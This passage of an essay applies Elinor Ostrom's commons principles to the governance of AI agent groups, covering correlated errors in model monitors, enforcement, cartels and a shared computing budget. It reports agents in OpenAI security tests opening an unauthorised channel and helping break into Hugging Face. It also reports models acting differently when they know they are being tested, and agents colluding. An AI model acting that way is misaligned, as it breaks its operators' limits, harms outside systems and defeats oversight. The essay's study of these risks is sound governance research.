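These were small models, but better ones may not be more independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies. Random guessing is a low baseline for a comparison with people, because some wrong answers tempt them too.

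*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of this correlation would occur even between careful human forecasters, because everyone gets surprising events wrong. The exact figures are therefore hard to interpret, but using models from several companies clearly doesn't guarantee independent judgement.

Correlated errors weaken monitoring as well as voting. Suppose each monitor misses a fifth of all violations, so *q* = 0.2. The chance that two monitors both miss one is

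*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

If one monitor misses 20 per cent of violations, adding a second with the same miss rate would reduce missed violations to 4 per cent if their errors were independent. A second copy of the same monitor would reduce them only to 15 per cent if the correlation between their errors (ρ) were 0.70. Kim and colleagues also found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because they marked answers as correct when they would have made the same mistakes.

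Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and model families, and recording each reviewer's judgement before they see the others' judgements. Giving copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, is an easier but partial remedy. In Begin's experiment, doing so reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

Similarity can be an advantage when agents need to coordinate. Five copies of a Qwen model divided their catch without exchanging messages, because each could work out the same plan. But agents can also coordinate on something their operators don't want. Törnberg describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests, which were supposed to work separately, found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts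 AI models. Arrangements that help agents cooperate therefore also need to limit what the agents cooperate to do.

### Local knowledge

The fishers of Alanya could map their fishing sites because they had worked there for years. A new agent starts with general knowledge from its training, which every copy of the model shares. It has to get local facts from logs, notes or its own trials. Its user may be the only one who knows some important facts, such as why one job can't wait until morning.

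Agents have an advantage over people in passing on knowledge. A young fisher needs years to learn what an older one knows, but an operator can copy an experienced agent's notes to a new agent immediately. If the notes contain errors, copying them to every agent would spread those errors through the whole group, so the group would still need some way to check the notes against the actual state of the resource.

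### What software makes easier

Ostrom had to estimate water theft in Castellón from old books of fines, whereas a system that allocates computing time can easily record every request. The log removes much of the routine work of monitoring, though it won't include agreements that operators make elsewhere.

Software can also apply a limit or collect a fine automatically, so no member has to volunteer to enforce the rule. This avoids second-order free-riding, at least for violations the software can recognise. But a program may enforce a bad rule without the discretion that the villagers of Hirano showed when families cut poles too early. Chan, Wei and colleagues propose ways to reverse an agent's actions after a mistake, though these can't help once an agent has used up the resource.

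The greatest advantage of AI agents may be that researchers can test institutions before using them. Nobody can rerun Törbel's history with different grazing rules. Törnberg proposes giving matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules, then comparing the results. Researchers could repeat each test many times and vary several rules at once. These comparisons are possible because agents are easy to copy, which also causes much of the trouble with reputation and voting.

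Such a test may still fail to predict how the institution will work in real use. *Institutional AI* cites evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. A public website will also attract unfamiliar agents, including some whose operators want to exploit its rules. Törnberg therefore recommends including deliberate attacks in the experiments. An institution that passes would still need monitoring, because operators will change their models and look for new loopholes.

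### The eight principles for AI agents

The table applies these differences to each of Ostrom's principles.

| Principle | What carries over | What needs a substitute | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Software can admit members and refuse outsiders. | Checks on operators must replace trust in an agent's name. | Will competing companies accept the same checks? |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits can follow the stock, the load and each member's contribution. | Logs and shared notes must replace years of experience. | Can agents invent suitable rules for an unfamiliar resource? |
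| Collective choice | Agents can propose rules and vote on them. | Votes per operator may have to replace votes per agent. | Do agents follow rules better if they chose them? |
| Monitoring | Logs can record every action on the shared system. | Different models must replace the independent eyes of neighbours. | How often will different models miss the same violation? |
| Graduated sanctions | Software can count offences and raise penalties. | The operator's record must replace the agent's, so that a new name doesn't clear it. | Do rising penalties work better than flat ones? |
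| Cheap conflict resolution | Software can handle simple appeals quickly and reverse some actions. | Appeals need a judge that is independent of the monitor and its model. | Will operators accept the decisions? |
| Recognised right to organise | A platform's owner can agree to respect a group's rules. | Operators must make legal agreements for their agents. | How much authority should people give such groups? |
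| Nested layers | Small groups can manage their own resources within shared limits. | Linked identifiers must connect agents to operators across groups. | Which decisions should each layer make? |

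## Who should hold authority over groups of AI agents?

Ostrom's seventh principle is that governments should respect the users' right to make their own rules. The people in her cases had a strong claim to that right because they usually knew the resource better than any official and lost their livelihood if their rules failed. AI agents can acquire local knowledge from logs and notes, but they have no livelihood to lose. If they waste a shared computing budget, the people whose tasks go unfinished bear the loss.

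Ostrom's seventh principle gives a group the chance to govern itself, but even among people, this autonomy did not guarantee success. Ostrom wrote in *Reformulating the Commons* that many communities with a high degree of autonomy had managed their resources very well for long periods, while others did nothing as their forests and inshore fisheries deteriorated.

### When a well-governed group harms outsiders

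The main objection to giving agents this freedom is that it could harm people outside the group. Ostrom judged institutions mainly by whether the resource lasted and its users kept cooperating. A price cartel can do well by similar standards. It has a list of members, a quota for each, someone who checks sales and a penalty for selling too much. Its members limit their sales much as fishers limit their catch, but this raises prices for their customers.

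When the two firms in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' test of enforcement divide the market instead of competing, we calculate that customers lose more than the firms gain. Sales of each product fall from about 73 units to 60, and together the firms earn about 711 more per round. The customers' benefit is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. For each product, this is *Q*²/4, where *Q* is the number of units sold, so it falls from about 1,344 to 900. Customers therefore lose about 889 over the two products.

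Agents may also organise themselves towards aims nobody assigned, as a large population of them did in OpenAI's tests in July 2026. Any right of agents to organise would therefore have to depend on how the group affects others, and someone outside the group would have to judge that.

### Enforcement that ignores the agents' values

Pierucci and colleagues would leave the agents almost no authority. They argue that training can give a model goals its developers did not intend, that a capable model may ignore an instruction that gets in its way, and that agents that behave well individually may still collude. They therefore want safety to depend on the consequences an agent faces for breaking a rule, whatever its values are. People follow rules partly out of moral commitment, emotion and concern for their reputation, but the researchers doubt that AI systems have reliable equivalents, so they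 rely on formal penalties alone.

In their model, an agent has no reason to depart from the desired outcome if the penalty is larger than anything it could gain by doing so. They also argue that rules are easier to check than agents. Testing every pair of agents for bad interactions takes 4,950 tests for 100 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. The rules need to be checked only once, however many agents there are, although someone must still monitor each agent.

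This argument has a gap that matters for cartels. The penalty in the model only has to exceed what one agent could gain by acting alone. In the competitive market, neither firm can gain by changing its output alone, so a penalty set this way could be close to zero, even though the two firms gain 711 by changing their output together. The model also defines the desired outcome as the one with the highest total payoff for the players, which is the cartel if the players are the two firms.

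The market experiment avoided both problems because the researchers decided in advance to protect the customers and set the fines accordingly. The approach moves the difficulty "from agent design to institutional design", as Pierucci and colleagues put it. An enforcement system can make agents obey, but somebody still has to decide whose interests the rules protect.

### Agents that care about the total

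Enforcement also requires evidence of what each agent did. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms whose agents build software together. A contract can require both agents to contribute, but if nobody can measure their effort, selfish agents will do as little as the contract allows.

The same problem arises whenever a contract has to treat two situations alike although they call for different actions. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang and colleagues prove that selfish agents will then fall short of the best total outcome on average, whatever rewards or penalties the contract sets. But the proof assumes that contracts are too coarse to make the best outcome stable for selfish agents, so it doesn't show how often contracts are that coarse. An early version of the paper said that no "realistic" mechanism could close the gap,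 while the conference abstract says that no "common" one can.

Their remedy is to build prosocial agents, which give weight to the group's total payoff *W* as well as their own payoff *u*. Such an agent maximises

*u* + λ*W*,

where λ is the weight it gives to the total. In the lake with a hundred fish, the user who once took 10 extra fish ended up 6 ahead, while the group as a whole lost 10. For a prosocial agent, the extra catch is worth 6 − 10λ, so it holds back if λ is above 0.6. It still needs to know the state of the lake to work this out.

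Huang and colleagues tested five models in a prisoner's dilemma in which each player also chose a level of effort that no contract could cover. The table shows how often the agents reached the best total outcome, averaged over the models.

| Instructions to the agents | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
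| Maximise the group's total | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

The results for selfish agents support the argument. Under an enforced contract, they cooperated 82 per cent of the time on the part it covered but often shirked on effort. The middle row is more favourable to contracts, because agents given neither a selfish nor a prosocial instruction did almost as well as prosocial ones once they had an agreement, even when nothing enforced it. Discussion had a similar effect on people in Ostrom's laboratory.

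In a fishing game, the agents were worse at writing contracts. Selfish groups with enforced contracts survived for 8.3 months, compared with 6.2 for those without, but they caught no more fish because they set their limits too low. The agents renegotiated clearly wasteful contracts in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which they could have improved them.

Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause a collapse, and suggest that agents could inspect each other's code before working together. In their experiments, the agents were made prosocial by a line in the prompt, which an operator could delete. *CoopEval* warns that simple ways of making models prosocial may not withstand real incentives and growing capabilities.

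Prosocial agents can also harm outsiders, depending on whose welfare *W* includes. If *W* includes only the two firms, prosocial firms have even more reason to divide the market, because that raises their joint profit. If *W* also includes the customers, dividing the market lowers it by about 178. Each firm still gains about 356, so it would prefer competition only if λ were above 2. Making agents prosocial, like the enforcement model, works only after somebody has decided whose welfare counts.

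### People set the aims, agents choose the methods

Törnberg would give people authority over groups of AI agents. He distinguishes what a group can accomplish from whether its work serves purposes that people have set, because a group can become more capable while drifting away from those purposes. He proposes seven principles and applies them to scientific publishing by AI agents.

| Principle | In scientific publishing |
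|---|---|
| Those who use a shared service help to provide it | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others |
| Those in authority answer for their decisions | Editors give reasons, and authors can appeal to someone independent |
| Separate bodies handle tasks that need different standards | One judges whether a finding is sound, another how much attention it deserves |
| Judgements stay independent | Reviewers come from different operators and model families |
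| Criticism leads to correction | Replications earn rewards, and corrections reach later papers that relied on the error |
| People direct, and agents choose how to proceed | People set research goals, and agents choose hypotheses and methods |
| Institutions learn from experience | Researchers compare rules on matched groups of agents and revise them |

Under the sixth principle, people decide on the group's aims and on which risks are acceptable, and agents can then work without asking permission at every step. Törnberg adds that the people in charge must answer to those affected. Without that condition, human authority would not solve the cartel problem, because the firms' owners might welcome the higher profits.

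He also warns that agents rewarded for reaching a fixed goal may neglect unexpected discoveries or pursue whatever is easiest to measure. Experiments can test whether agents keep to a goal, but they cannot establish whether the goal is legitimate. The seven principles are proposals rather than findings. Törnberg's journal for AI agents implements five of them, but he presents it as an illustration and reports no comparison with other rules.

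### Designed economies and shared infrastructure

People can also exercise authority through the design of markets. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect AI agents to form an economy that nobody planned, closely tied to the human one. A crisis among agents could then spread to the human economy, much as automated trading probably helped cause the sudden stock market crash of May 2010. Tomašev and colleagues propose building agent markets deliberately, with limits on how far a crisis can spread.

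In one design by Tomašev and colleagues, every user receives the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents bid for scarce resources such as computing time. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Prices would reveal what each user wants most without a central planner. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better, so equal budgets might not produce fair results. People without agents would need some other way to take part.

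One proposal has three levels of oversight. Automated monitors would flag suspicious behaviour, automated judges could temporarily freeze an account, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. The law would also treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable body, much as it treats a company. That could help when no single agent is clearly to blame, but the group could pay for the harm only if its operators had set money aside.

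*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, by Eduardo Garrido-Merchán, treats AI itself as the commons. It divides AI into five layers that people could manage together: data, computing power, models, shared knowledge such as benchmarks, and energy. It then uses Ostrom's eight principles to classify existing institutions, such as data cooperatives and public computing centres.

Of the first four layers, computing power is the clearest case of one person's use leaving less for others. It is also easy to measure and withhold, so its owners tend to keep others out. Public computing programmes do well on monitoring and official recognition, but their users often have little say in the rules.

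The seventh principle is easier to defend if people are the community, because it then protects people's right to organise. The agents are more like the herdsmen whom Törbel's cow owners hired for the summer pasture. A herdsman may know best where the cows should graze on a given day, but that doesn't entitle him to decide who owns the pasture.

### Dividing a computing budget

These positions could be combined using Ostrom's three levels of rules. At the constitutional level, people would decide who belongs, whose interests count and what the group may never do. They would also set the collective-choice procedure for changing rules. Agents could then use that procedure to adjust the operational rules, which govern daily use. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) makes a related point about the components of a single AI system. It argues that a person has to decide the basic structure,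 because a player cannot learn how many players a game should have by playing it.

Suppose four university laboratories share 1,000 hours of processor time a night, and each runs several agents. Authority could be divided like this:

| Decision | What people decide | What agents may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A board with one member from each laboratory admits new laboratories, which register their agents. | Which agent does which job |
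| Total use | The university sets the limit after consulting others who share its machines and electricity. | When to run jobs within the limit |
| Shares | The board guarantees each laboratory 150 hours. | How to divide the remaining hours |
| Penalties | The board sets a scale from a warning to suspension, and takes overuse out of the laboratory's later allowance. | Whether to excuse a small first mistake |
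| Appeals | A panel that includes an outsider makes the final decision. | Whether to pause a penalty until the panel meets |

Each laboratory's agents share one vote, so a laboratory can't gain voting power by running more agents. One night the laboratories ask for 1,100 hours, 100 more than the limit. Laboratory D needs only 50 of its guaranteed hours and the others receive their 150 each, which leaves 500 hours to divide. The agents can divide these in proportion to the unmet requests, or they can vote to serve laboratory C first because it has a deadline in the morning.

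| Laboratory | Hours requested | Proportional division | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 400 | 390 |
| B | 350 | 317 | 310 |
| C | 250 | 233 | 250 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The agents can make this choice in seconds, without consulting the board. But if A, B and C vote to abolish D's guarantee, the vote has no effect. A vote by all four to use 1,200 hours also has no effect, because the extra 200 would come from people outside the group.

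The levels are harder to separate than the table suggests. Suppose the agents may define which jobs are urgent, and three laboratories' agents adopt a definition that D's work never meets. D keeps its 150 hours but may get no spare time for months. The agents have changed only an operational rule, but the effect is close to changing D's membership. The board therefore has to examine how the hours are divided over time, as well as which rules the agents have passed.

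### Is this still self-governance?

The agents in this example don't govern themselves in Ostrom's sense, because the board can withdraw their right to choose at any time. Ostrom saw limits to relying on local users alone and favoured polycentric systems, in which several centres of authority act independently and a local group's power does not depend on a central body's permission.

If the laboratories are the users, the arrangement is much closer to what Ostrom described. They make the main rules, share the consequences when someone breaks them, and have an easy way to settle disputes, and the university respects their right to organise. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* identifies collective choice as the principle that most clearly separates a commons from a company or a regulator. If a cloud provider imposed the same table on its customers, their agents would be just as free,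 but the customers would not be governing themselves.

The arrangement keeps some benefits of local rule-making. Agents can use what they know about tonight's jobs, and other groups can try different methods and compare results. People often follow rules more faithfully when they have chosen them, but it is less clear that agents will. The laboratories' staff might, since their representatives helped write the main rules.

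Limited authority could also leave the group unable to adapt. The fishers of Mawelle ran their rotation well but could not limit the number of nets themselves. Similarly, if demand for computing time doubles in a week and the board meets once a term, a guarantee of 150 hours may become wasteful long before anyone can change it. The board could let the agents lower the guarantee to as little as 120 hours in an emergency, provided they lower it equally for everyone.

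The opposite danger is that agents keep a bad rule they are free to change, as they usually did in Huang's fishing game. An expiry date would help. If each method of dividing the spare hours lapsed after 30 nights, the agents would have to look at the results before renewing it.

The laboratories could also test whether letting the agents choose how to divide the spare hours works better than a fixed rule set by the board. The agents would choose in some weeks and follow the rule in others. The board could then compare how much valuable work each laboratory finished, how often agents broke the rules and what burdens fell on people outside. If the agents' choices bring no improvement, the fixed rule would be preferable because it is easier to supervise.
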